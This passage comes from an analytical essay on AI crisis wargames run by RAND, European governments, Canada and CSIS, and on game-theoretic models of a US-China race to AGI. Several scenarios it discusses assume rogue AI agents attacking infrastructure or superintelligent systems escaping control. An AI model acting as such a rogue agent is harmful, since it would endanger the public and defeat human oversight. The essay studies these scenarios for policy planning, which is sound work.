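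Two groups could therefore read the evidence the same way, put the chance that China was responsible at 60%, and still give the President opposite advice. RAND could separate the two causes of disagreement by asking each player, before the discussion, how likely each suspect was to be responsible and how bad each possible mistake would be. Smith and colleagues show that attribution mattered in every run, but they don't report how many groups thought China was the most likely culprit or how sure those groups were.

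The players also had a third choice, which was to take steps that made sense whoever was guilty while investigators kept working. These "no-regret" options, as the players called them, included protecting critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses. A government that fears another attack like the one on Los Angeles has a reason to go beyond these options even if it is only 60% sure who is responsible.

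This is the exercise's most valuable result for crisis planners. Better investigators would help, but so would backup systems for water and power, or anything else that made it safer to wait for the investigators. The players listed investigation and resilience as separate items in their discussions, although money spent on one reduces the need for the other.

Once players in all four runs knew about the rogue AI, they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up beforehand so that both sides would know how to use it. They also wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications,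 in which case the President might have no safe way to call anyone.

Even then, the players asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. This was reasonable, but it could undermine the cooperation they hoped for, because Beijing might mistake precautionary US military movements for the start of an attack.

### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues published the make-up of each group. The totals below are sums of their figures.

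| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only about a third of the players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 were in one room. Most players in the third run were junior analysts. The results therefore shouldn't be described as the views of 50 officials. The officials who took part were well chosen for the purpose, however. They came from the defence, foreign, finance and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations.

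The uneven groups allow a rough check on whether having held office changed players' views. The argument about attribution and the wish to work with China on a rogue AI appeared in all four runs, both among eleven people from government and among twelve people, nine of them junior analysts. If having held office had changed these views a great deal, the fourth run would probably have stood out, and it apparently didn't. But both groups had the same scenario and briefing, which may have mattered more than anything in the players' backgrounds.

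The players were probably all more interested in AI than a real cabinet would be. RAND recruited first from offices that deal with AI policy, then from other agencies with national security duties, and added people who had shown an interest in the subject. Four such groups might suspect a runaway AI in the first hour, while a Treasury Secretary who had never considered the possibility might take days, and China would be the familiar suspect until then.

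The researchers also changed the scenario and the courses of action slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible for an exploratory exercise, but it means the four runs are not exact repetitions. The courses of action matter because, in the first turn, the scenario already has the government considering military options against suspected states and the shutdown of digital systems. When players then discuss deterring China and shutting systems down, they are partly choosing from options they were given.

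The exercise is also not evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack, because the designers assumed that they could. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) discusses AI companies that reportedly rehearse for the day after a major cyberattack. He objects that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, as they have during thirty years of warnings about cyber catastrophe, and argues that these warnings assume the public will panic. Players in two of the four Robot Insurgency runs did worry about panic, and then disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

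### The belief that the first to AGI wins

The players in Robot Insurgency disagreed about a fact that investigators could eventually settle, whereas Two Moonshots, a scenario that RAND ran six times, depends on a belief about the future. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario's two turns. In the first, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers to be AGI and asks the government for direct support.

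Players disagreed about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente, or lasting understanding, with China.

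These associations don't prove that the belief produced the recommendation, because participants arrived with different opinions. A former official who has distrusted Beijing for twenty years may already favour tough measures and find the idea of a first-mover advantage convincing because it justifies them. The scenario may also have strengthened the belief, since a rival that spends $200 billion on a one-year sprint evidently thinks being first is valuable.

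If the belief drives the advice, a convincing study showing that an AGI lead would last only months could change what the committee tells a president. The same study would change little if general attitudes to China drive both the belief and the advice. RAND could test which explanation is right by giving a randomly chosen half of the groups an intelligence assessment that the lead would be brief, and keeping everything else the same.

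The choice is hardest for people who believe both that AGI gives a permanent advantage and that a hurried AGI might kill everyone, because they have strong reasons both to race and not to. As in the race games, much depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with catastrophe, and on whether an agreement could be checked. Players in all camps wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims about AI. Hawks could use that ability to assess whether China's programme was on schedule, and negotiators to check whether China was keeping a promise.

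Players' sense of how much time they had to respond also depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Two people could both say that China was a year from AGI, with one imagining a very good office assistant and the other a system that designs weapons. Some of the apparent disagreement about China may have come from players defining the term differently.

### A defensive system that looked like a threat

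*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on six sessions held in 2025, describes the Cyber Surprise scenario. American intelligence learns that China has an AI called LING MAO that automates software work, including the repair of security holes. As the AI comes into use, the United States starts to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers cyber disruptions just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't rule out that the AI is acting on its own or that somebody else is exploiting the confusion.

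The players knew no more about the attacker than those in Robot Insurgency did, yet the article reports that they were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to use whatever access remained before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Some raised the idea of stealing the model.

One reason may be that these actions don't depend on attribution. The case for sabotaging LING MAO rests on what it is doing to American intelligence, which was clear from the first turn, regardless of who launched the later attacks. The players also had less time to investigate because their access was disappearing. In Robot Insurgency they could start with no-regret actions and find out more, but here they would lose some of the tools they might want to use with each day they spent investigating.

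LING MAO's visible activity in the first turn was repairing software. The situation was what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer and thereby makes another feel less safe. A Chinese official would presumably have said that closing holes that foreign spies were using is the most defensive thing a government can do, and that an American strike in reply would be an unprovoked attack. Nobody in the room was assigned to argue this. The American players could have worked it out themselves, and perhaps some did, but someone playing Beijing would have had a reason to insist on it.

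The players' willingness to escalate is still worth taking seriously because they included analysts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials, and because fear of permanently losing an advantage is a common reason for states to act early. The exercise makes it more believable that a US government would consider sabotage in this position. Whether it would go ahead would depend partly on the retaliation it expected, which the players could only imagine.

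### Pandemics, propaganda and unemployment

In other scenarios, players focused even less on Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a biological weapons scenario with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

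Players' advice depended partly on whether AI only helps people who could already make such weapons or changes what is possible. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular dangerous groups, and when the United States should threaten or retaliate. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance, which helps against a virus from any source. The Robot Insurgency players made the same kind of no-regret choice when they could not identify the attacker.

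RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Although the designers had made China responsible, players struggled to work out who was behind events quickly enough to respond, because real protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage had become mixed up. They thought that the United States and its allies should identify attackers and respond jointly, but lacked the arrangements to do so.

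These games can show how confusing such a campaign would be from inside the White House, but not that China would wage one. The players included law students and academics as well as former federal officials, so the difficulty may also be partly due to inexperience.

China also figured indirectly in a fourth set of games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games in which AI disrupts the economy. Players found no easy way to choose between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China, which they feared would worsen unrest at home, and going slowly, which they feared would lose ground to China. In Two Moonshots, the argument for slowing down came from people worried about unsafe AI. A government might also want a slower race because its voters are losing their jobs, and that could bring politicians who care little about rogue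 AI into negotiations.

In October 2026, RAND also published a synthesis of 26 games about losing control of AI. The games used five scenarios, including one about energy on the Korean Peninsula and another about energy in Europe. Like the rest of the series, the synthesis collects the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players considered necessary. It therefore adds evidence about the preparations players want, but provides little evidence about what foreign governments would do.

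### Counting the same games twice

Three of RAND's reports combine games from several scenarios:

| Report | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Korean Peninsula energy, Remote Control |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
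| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or set there |

The table's last row comes from RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. The three reports' counts add up to 69 games, and the five scenarios with their own counts (Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare) bring the total to 102. The number of separate games is almost certainly lower. Business and Civil Society appears in two of the syntheses, whose dates overlap by nine months. The first and third rows probably both include the European Energy games, and the 26 games in the first row probably include the six Cyber Surprise sessions of 2025. RAND's summaries don't give the number of games the reports share.

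If 20 games overlapped, for example, the 102 reported games would be only 82 distinct games. This wouldn't invalidate the research, but it would make agreement between the reports weaker evidence. When two syntheses both find that governments can't evaluate AI systems independently, they may agree partly because both drew on the same players' remarks.

The games are also similar in ways that adding up their results can't correct for. One institution designs the scenarios, has facilitators focus on the same three headings, and recruits participants from the same circles. For the economic synthesis, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and people then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. Such a summary will tend to emphasize recurring themes and may omit an unusual remark that a human reader would have noticed.

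### European cabinets and an ordinary Canadian meeting room

In the exercises described so far, participants played the American government. In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, took the same format to three European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of 15 to 20 people in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played their country's cabinet. These groups consisted entirely of senior officials, unlike most of the American ones.

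In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some power over FlowGPT's developer but almost none over a model that was already on thousands of computers.

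The officials spent a good deal of time debating whether they faced a crisis. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and nobody had agreed in advance what number or pace of attacks would count as a national emergency. Acting against the developer was also painful, because it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company and damaging an asset it had paid for. The officials could not check the risk themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

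The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They thought that international cooperation was necessary, since both the models and the attacks crossed borders, but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly.

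Canada's exercise was a different kind of event. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought about 30 people to a full-day workshop in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a mixed group of security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Participants received a background paper beforehand and discussed five possible states of the world in 2030:

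- AI progress stalls at about its present level.
- Advanced AI falls short of AGI and mostly obeys its users, but society has come to depend on it in dangerous ways.
- Two or more actors have superintelligent AI that they can control.
- A single actor has it.
- One or more superintelligent systems escape control.

This was a workshop by Bartels's distinction, and it produced advice. The report recommends that leading AI powers negotiate arms-control agreements, and that no one develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. It also suggests protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that if one country attacks another's AI project, both know what to expect and the conflict is less likely to escalate.

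If the leading powers won't cooperate, the report recommends that other governments lay the foundations of agreements the leading powers could join later. A country like Canada could play this role. It is hard to know how much of this advice came from the participating officials, because the executive summary combines their discussion with background literature, and one of its two writers directs a programme that promotes international governance of AI.

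### Whether they chose differently from Americans

The Americans argued about whether to confront China, the Europeans argued about whether to confront their own company, and the Canadian workshop recommended treaties. These differences don't support a theory of national character, because the three groups were answering different questions.

FlowGPT's scenario has criminals but no hostile state, so the European officials had no state to deter with warships. Robot Insurgency makes China a suspect and offers military options in the first turn. German officials with that briefing and American forces might also have argued about the Taiwan Strait for an hour. An American cabinet that had funded FlowGPT would presumably also have hesitated to act against it. Two Moonshots came close to that situation when an American company asked for help, and players often recommended investment, looser energy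 rules and access to government data, in some cases classified data.

There are good reasons to expect some real difference in how these countries would behave. The United States could hope to win a race to AGI, while Canada and the Netherlands have little chance of winning and so have less to lose from an agreement to slow it down. France and Germany depend on American companies and the American military, which gives them reason to avoid a break with Washington. These reasons are based on the countries' positions, and the exercises neither support nor contradict them.

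American and European players both wanted their governments to be able to examine AI systems without relying on what developers chose to disclose. Both wanted plans and diplomatic channels in place before a crisis, and both found that cooperation was hard to start during one. This agreement across different scenarios and countries is moderately good evidence that officials see these as real gaps. However, all the exercises invited players to think about what was missing, which weakens the evidence.

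A fair comparison between countries would need games with the same scenario, length and briefing, apart from national details, and players of similar rank. RAND is well placed to try this because it has already held 17 games in Europe or with European settings. One German group could play Two Moonshots as the American Principals Committee, which would show something about the effect of nationality, and another could play it as the German cabinet, which would show something about the effect of Germany's position. The difference between the two results would be more interesting than either alone.

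### When the rival answers back

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives took part in an exercise in which China did respond. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted it, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The players came from the committee on homeland security and the committee on China. They acted as officials and advisers who command forces or investigate attacks, which legislators don't do in their own jobs.

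The scenario, according to an account published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, is set in the summer of 2027. China begins a huge military exercise around Taiwan, and American officials can't tell whether it is a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Analysts suspect Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make matters worse.

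In the wargame that CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes, an AI agent trained on public material about American and Chinese cyber strategy chose China's attacks. It concentrated on the private logistics firms that the military depends on. By the third move, the American side was still trying to defend many systems at once, and the agent attacked logistics software that nobody was protecting. It corrupted the data that planners use to schedule cargo and assign scarce transport.

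The lawmakers chose to spread their defences and had to deal with the consequence in the next move, which taught them something about their own plan. RAND's design can't produce this kind of result, because designers who script the second turn in advance don't know which systems the players will leave open.

It is less clear whether they learned anything about China. The agent's picture of Chinese strategy came from public documents and academic research, so it may reproduce what outside analysts already believe about Beijing. Its only job was to attack networks, whereas a real Chinese leadership could stop, offer talks or decide that the exercise had served its purpose. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, concluded afterwards that this was the time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". Without a record of what the players thought before the game,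 there is no way to tell whether playing against the agent changed anyone's mind.

Robot Insurgency needs a second side even more than the Taiwan game did, because its most hopeful result concerns cooperation. Players in all four runs wanted China's help against the rogue AI. Suppose a group had blamed China in the first turn and recommended sending ships to the Taiwan Strait. Because the scenario is scripted, the group would then turn to Beijing for help as though the ships had never sailed. Smith and colleagues ask players at the end to reconsider their first advice, but they don't report how many groups wished they had given different advice, which would show how often the mistake happened.

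A Chinese team would want to know who had built the agents, and might suspect an American laboratory. It might refuse to let foreigners near its networks, or agree only if the American ships left first. The chance of cooperation is the chance that Washington offers it multiplied by the chance that Beijing accepts the offer. If Washington would offer it nine times in ten and Beijing would accept half of those offers, the two countries would cooperate 45% of the time. The exercises provide some evidence about how often Washington would offer cooperation, but none about how often Beijing would accept. Beijing would probably accept less often if Washington had spent the previous week preparing for war.

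RAND has built other games to study how states react to each other, including Tsunami, described in its *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), and Breakwater, described in its *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Even without a Chinese team, the Day After series could answer more questions than it does now. Smith and colleagues plan to give some later groups the means to identify the attacker quickly. If they chose those groups at random and kept the rest of the scenario fixed, they could measure how much identifying the attacker sooner reduces the pressure to confront China.

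Comparing groups with and without the new means would take a fair number of runs. Suppose eight of ten groups without the new means recommended moving against China, but only three of ten groups with them did. A gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the new means made no difference. But RAND has already run hundreds of these exercises, and 20 more on a single question would take 40 hours of play.

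## Games and models of United States–China rivalry and negotiation

In some exercises, people play both Washington and Beijing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one for 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. It was set in 2026, and a US team and a Chinese team each tried to reach AGI first. An hour into play, the US team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

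The ruling is plausible, because China would have less to lose from a war if Washington had already cut off its supply of chips made in Taiwan. But Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and no invasion followed, though a complete ban on the eve of AGI would be a much harsher step. The moderator, not the Chinese team, connected the ban to an invasion. The team's reply would be better evidence than the moderator's odds, since the team could also have smuggled chips, retaliated in trade or offered a deal.

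A game's rules can also determine the result regardless of how China would behave. In the CSIS wargame with an AI agent playing Beijing, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, freight rail and airports. CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, which should help it choose realistic targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 100 tokens and the side with more tokens on a target wins it. A defender who puts ten tokens on every target loses five of them to an attacker who puts 20 on each of those five. Any competent attacker would do the same, so a result like this mainly shows the weakness of an evenly spread defence and is hardly any evidence about Beijing.

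The skill of the rival's player also matters. In one run of Intelligence Rising, an experienced player played China and put large resources into secret moves from the start. China rolled badly in the first two rounds, but the recurring benefits of those moves still gave it a powerful cyber advantage. A beginner might have produced a much weaker China, which would have given the other teams a different idea of the danger.

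### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND designed Tsunami to explore how the development and deployment of AGI would affect relations between states. The leaders in the game have to integrate AGI into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges. Race games tend to end once somebody has built AGI, so they leave out the period that shows how much a country gains from building it first. A rival that builds AGI second could still catch up if the first country's army and factories are slow to adopt it.

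RAND built Breakwater to study when competitors might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow down a rival's AI industry, how their beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The attacker could be a state that is behind or a leader trying to secure its position.

Suppose a government thinks its rival has an 80% chance of reaching AGI first, and that bombing the rival's data centres would cut this to 60%. If the government rates the harm of coming second at 100, the attack lowers its expected harm by 20. It has a reason to attack if it expects the combined harm from retaliation, lost trade and the risk of a wider war to be less than 20.

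How much an attack can achieve depends on how soon AGI will arrive. If AGI is a year away, destroying data centres that take six months to replace could decide who gets it. If AGI is ten years away, the rival has time to rebuild, and the same attack might change almost nothing. A government that wrongly believes AGI is imminent could therefore start a war and gain very little from it.

The calculation also suggests that an attack would be less tempting if the rival had spare data centres elsewhere, since bombing some of them might cut its chances only from 80% to 78%. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this kind of resilience for the American AI industry, along with defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy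 is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Games with human players can show whether people think about an attack this way. Players might forget that a rival can rebuild, or refuse to attack even when the numbers favour it. It is too early to conclude from Breakwater how often each of these happens, since RAND calls its findings from the first plays initial observations and hypotheses.

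### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies the race without human players. Its model is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In its usual form, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep silent than if both betray.

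In the AGI version, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The model needs four quantities:

- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that builds it first.
- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, so *A* − *B* is the first-mover advantage.
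- *x* is the chance that a country developing at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer if either of them accelerates, for example from an AI that nobody controls or from a war.

A country's average payoff then depends on the two choices as follows:

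| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We stay at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| We accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, we suffer the harm *c* whatever we do, so our choice affects only who wins. Accelerating raises our chance of winning from *x* to 0.5, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is always positive, so we should accelerate too.

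Now suppose the rival stays at baseline. Accelerating raises our chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth the same amount, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). But this time our decision brings about the harm. We should accelerate only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this holds, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* when they could have had 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. When *c* is the larger side, holding back is the better choice against a rival that also holds back. The countries are then in a coordination game, where both holding back and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing only its own choice.

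If, for example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the extra chance of winning is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives our payoff for a harm below 16 and for one above it.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only we accelerate | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the harm is 10, we race, because racing gets us 66 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if it races. The rival reasons the same way, so both get 50. If the harm is 30, we prefer the 60 we get if both hold back to the 46 we get by racing alone. But if we expect the rival to race, we still race, because 30 is better than 14.

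Cooperation is easier to sustain in the model than Abraham and colleagues imply when they summarise their result as a comparison between the risks of acceleration and the benefits of being first. In the example, the full first-mover advantage is 80, but accelerating alone improves a country's chance of winning by only 20 percentage points, so a harm of just over 16 is enough to make restraint stable. If a catastrophe would harm each country by 1,000 on the same scale, acceleration has to add only about 1.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe before a country prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Leaders who take the danger even moderately seriously may already be in the coordination game, where their main problem is trust.

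We can also use the model to work out how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. Let *g* be (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and *q* be the country's estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. Restraint beats racing by *c* − *g* if the rival holds back, and racing beats restraint by *g* if the rival races. Restraint is therefore better on average when *q*(*c* − *g*) > (1 − *q*)*g*, which simplifies to *q* > *g*/*c*. The country must be at least 53% sure of its rival if the harm is 30, but only 10% sure if the harm is 160. Inspections that raise its confidence from 40% to 60% would change its best choice if the harm is 30, but not if it is 160 or 10.

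### Assumptions that change the answer

In the model, a second racer adds no danger, so a country always wants to race if its rival is racing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change. In Intelligence Rising, which uses separate safety rolls, a second racer adds danger. In the worked example, if joining the race added more than 16 to the harm, a country would do better to let its rival race alone.

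The basic model also assumes that the two countries agree about the danger. If they disagree, one unworried government is enough to start a race, however worried the other is. Suppose Washington puts the harm at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this and races too, although it would have preferred joint restraint.

If the contest has several rounds, each a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries know how many there will be, the model predicts that they will race from the first round. Neither can be punished for racing in the last round, so both race then. Because they will race in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Since real governments don't know when AGI will arrive, Abraham and colleagues give it a fixed chance of arriving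 in each round. They then consider a strict agreement under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

When the harm is 10, both countries race if they choose only once. For simplicity, this example assumes that the pace of development doesn't affect what they gain in the meantime. A country that cheats gets its advantage of 16 only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. If the chance of that is 10%, cheating brings an average gain of 1.6, which is less than the harm of 10 it makes certain. If the chance is 70%, the average gain is 11.2, which exceeds the harm. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection can preserve an agreement that would otherwise fail.

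This result depends on the assumption that once the other country responds, the cheating country loses its lead and both again have an even chance of coming first, which favours cooperation. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, early discoveries speed up later ones. If a few months of secret work produced an AI that made its developers permanently faster, detection would have to come much sooner to deter cheating.

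Profits earned before AGI arrives can also work against cooperation. With the earlier harm of 30, each country preferred restraint by 14 points, which made restraint stable. That can change if each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% in each round, nine rounds pass first on average. A country that earns 1.6 more per round by racing alone than by restraint then gains an extra 14.4, which is enough to make it race. Ordinary commercial income may therefore make a pause harder for a government to accept than any hope of dominating the world does.

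### A model in which both sides sabotage

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country can speed up but cannot attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage. Its first model, which the United States and China play once, is again a prisoner's dilemma, with sabotage as the way to defect. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side's incentives lead to mutual sabotage.

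Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of striking first and "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI. He finds that each addition intensifies competition and makes the situation less stable. Conditions that could favour cooperation on limiting AI's spread appear only when he includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

In both models, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile. Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's model but can help in that of Abraham and colleagues. It supports cooperation when a country has something valuable to lose in later rounds and can still punish a cheat, but may undermine it if each round is another opportunity to cripple the rival. Neither result comes from observing governments, so the disagreement is about which assumptions describe the race better.

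### What human players add

If a model's payoffs make racing the best choice in every case, there is little to learn from watching people work this out. The same applies to a game whose scoring rewards racing, as Intelligence Rising's does.

Human players are much more useful where the model has more than one stable outcome. With a harm of 30, joint restraint and a race are both stable, and the model doesn't determine which of them two governments would reach. That could depend on whether someone makes a clear offer early, how the governments' last deal turned out, or whether the two leaders get along. A game with both sides present can show how players reach one outcome or the other. Repeating it with and without inspections could measure how much the inspections help.

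A government in the formal race chooses only its speed, but players in the games have also promised rivals their autonomy, stolen AI models and tried to recruit third countries. Some of these moves change the payoffs. If a credible promise of autonomy raised the value of coming second from 20 to 60, the first-mover advantage in the worked example would fall to 40 and the gain from racing alone to 8. A harm of 10 would then be enough to make restraint stable. Frelinger and Mueller's defences could have a similar effect, since a country that can protect itself has less to fear from coming second.

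The basic model also excludes misunderstanding, because both countries see the same facts and know that they do. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that the competition depends on expectations about the future, which leaves many possibilities for misunderstanding and self-created fears. In a game with secret information, one team may see a new data centre as a commercial investment while the other sees it as the start of a sprint. The players can compare notes afterwards to find out where the misunderstanding began.

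Researchers could combine a model with a game by privately asking players to estimate the four quantities before each decision. If a player holds back even though their estimates make racing the best choice, they are following some rule that the model lacks, perhaps a moral one. A player who races when their estimates favour joint restraint may distrust the other team. Researchers could settle this by asking the player how likely the other team is to hold back and comparing the answer with *g*/*c*.

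### Whether the games and the models agree

The games and models agree fairly well that one willing government isn't enough. The model with unequal fears predicts that a worried China would fail, as it did in the AI Futures Project's exercise. But it equally predicts failure when only Washington is worried, so it doesn't explain why the American-led pause worked. The symmetrical model leaves out the leader's greater bargaining power.

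The model and the games also both suggest that talks are more likely to succeed if they start early. In the model, cooperation becomes harder as the chance that AGI arrives in the next round rises, and in the race games, late negotiations usually failed. But players know when the session will end, so the model with a fixed number of rounds fits them better than it fits real governments.

Belief in a first-mover advantage pushes in the same direction in RAND's model, Tsunami and Breakwater, and in Two Moonshots, where players who held it wanted a more aggressive response. I would give this agreement limited weight because the same RAND centre produced both. Abraham and colleagues particularly thank Joel Predd, who led the Two Moonshots report, for his comments, and they also thank Frelinger and Mueller. Colleagues can easily share assumptions, and if this belief was built into both the scenario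 and the equations, the two results are not independent evidence for it.

The games match the model less well on the effect of danger. In the model, a large enough shared harm makes restraint stable. Many Intelligence Rising players worried about AI safety, but no team delayed deployment because of that worry. Distrust or the scoring could explain this. The model allows both restraint and racing when the danger is high, so almost any behaviour is consistent with it and the games cannot confirm it on this point.

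Axios reports that governments in the games sometimes launched military attacks when they fell behind. The basic race model leaves out this behaviour, the most alarming in the games. Root's model includes strikes and also suggests that falling behind can lead to an attack, but this result depends on the losses from war that the modeller assumed.

### An agreement between the real governments

In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes the agreement as modest in scope but a possible foundation for talks about restraint in other uses of AI. It also argues that such progress will take deliberate diplomacy, even though both governments want to avoid an accidental war and neither can deal with every misuse of AGI alone.

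Under the race model, this was an easy promise to make, because a government gains little by letting an AI launch its missiles and has a reason to keep humans in charge whatever its rival does. Each side would be much more tempted to break a promise to slow down AGI. The agreement is good evidence that Beijing and Washington can make a joint statement about a dangerous use of AI while relations are poor, but weak evidence that they would accept limits on a technology in which each hopes to lead.

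According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, the statement followed careful and often halting dialogue, which people outside government kept going across American administrations when there was no formal engagement. Players in a race game normally have to invent a treaty in minutes. A designer could instead give both teams a text that experts outside government had drafted years earlier, and see whether they reached agreement more often than teams without a draft.

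Simulations with Chinese participants would also help with mirror-imaging, the habit of playing a foreign government as if it reasoned like one's own. Games invite this when Western players or an AI agent stand in for Beijing, as they often do. A retired Chinese official would know which ministries a leader consults in a crisis and how Beijing would be likely to read an American offer, but might also repeat the government's public position, especially if colleagues at home will hear about the game. Even so, if a Chinese player rejected the scenario itself, for example by denying that Beijing saw AGI as a race, the designers would learn something important about the payoffs they had written down.

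## Experimental wargames with human teams and language models

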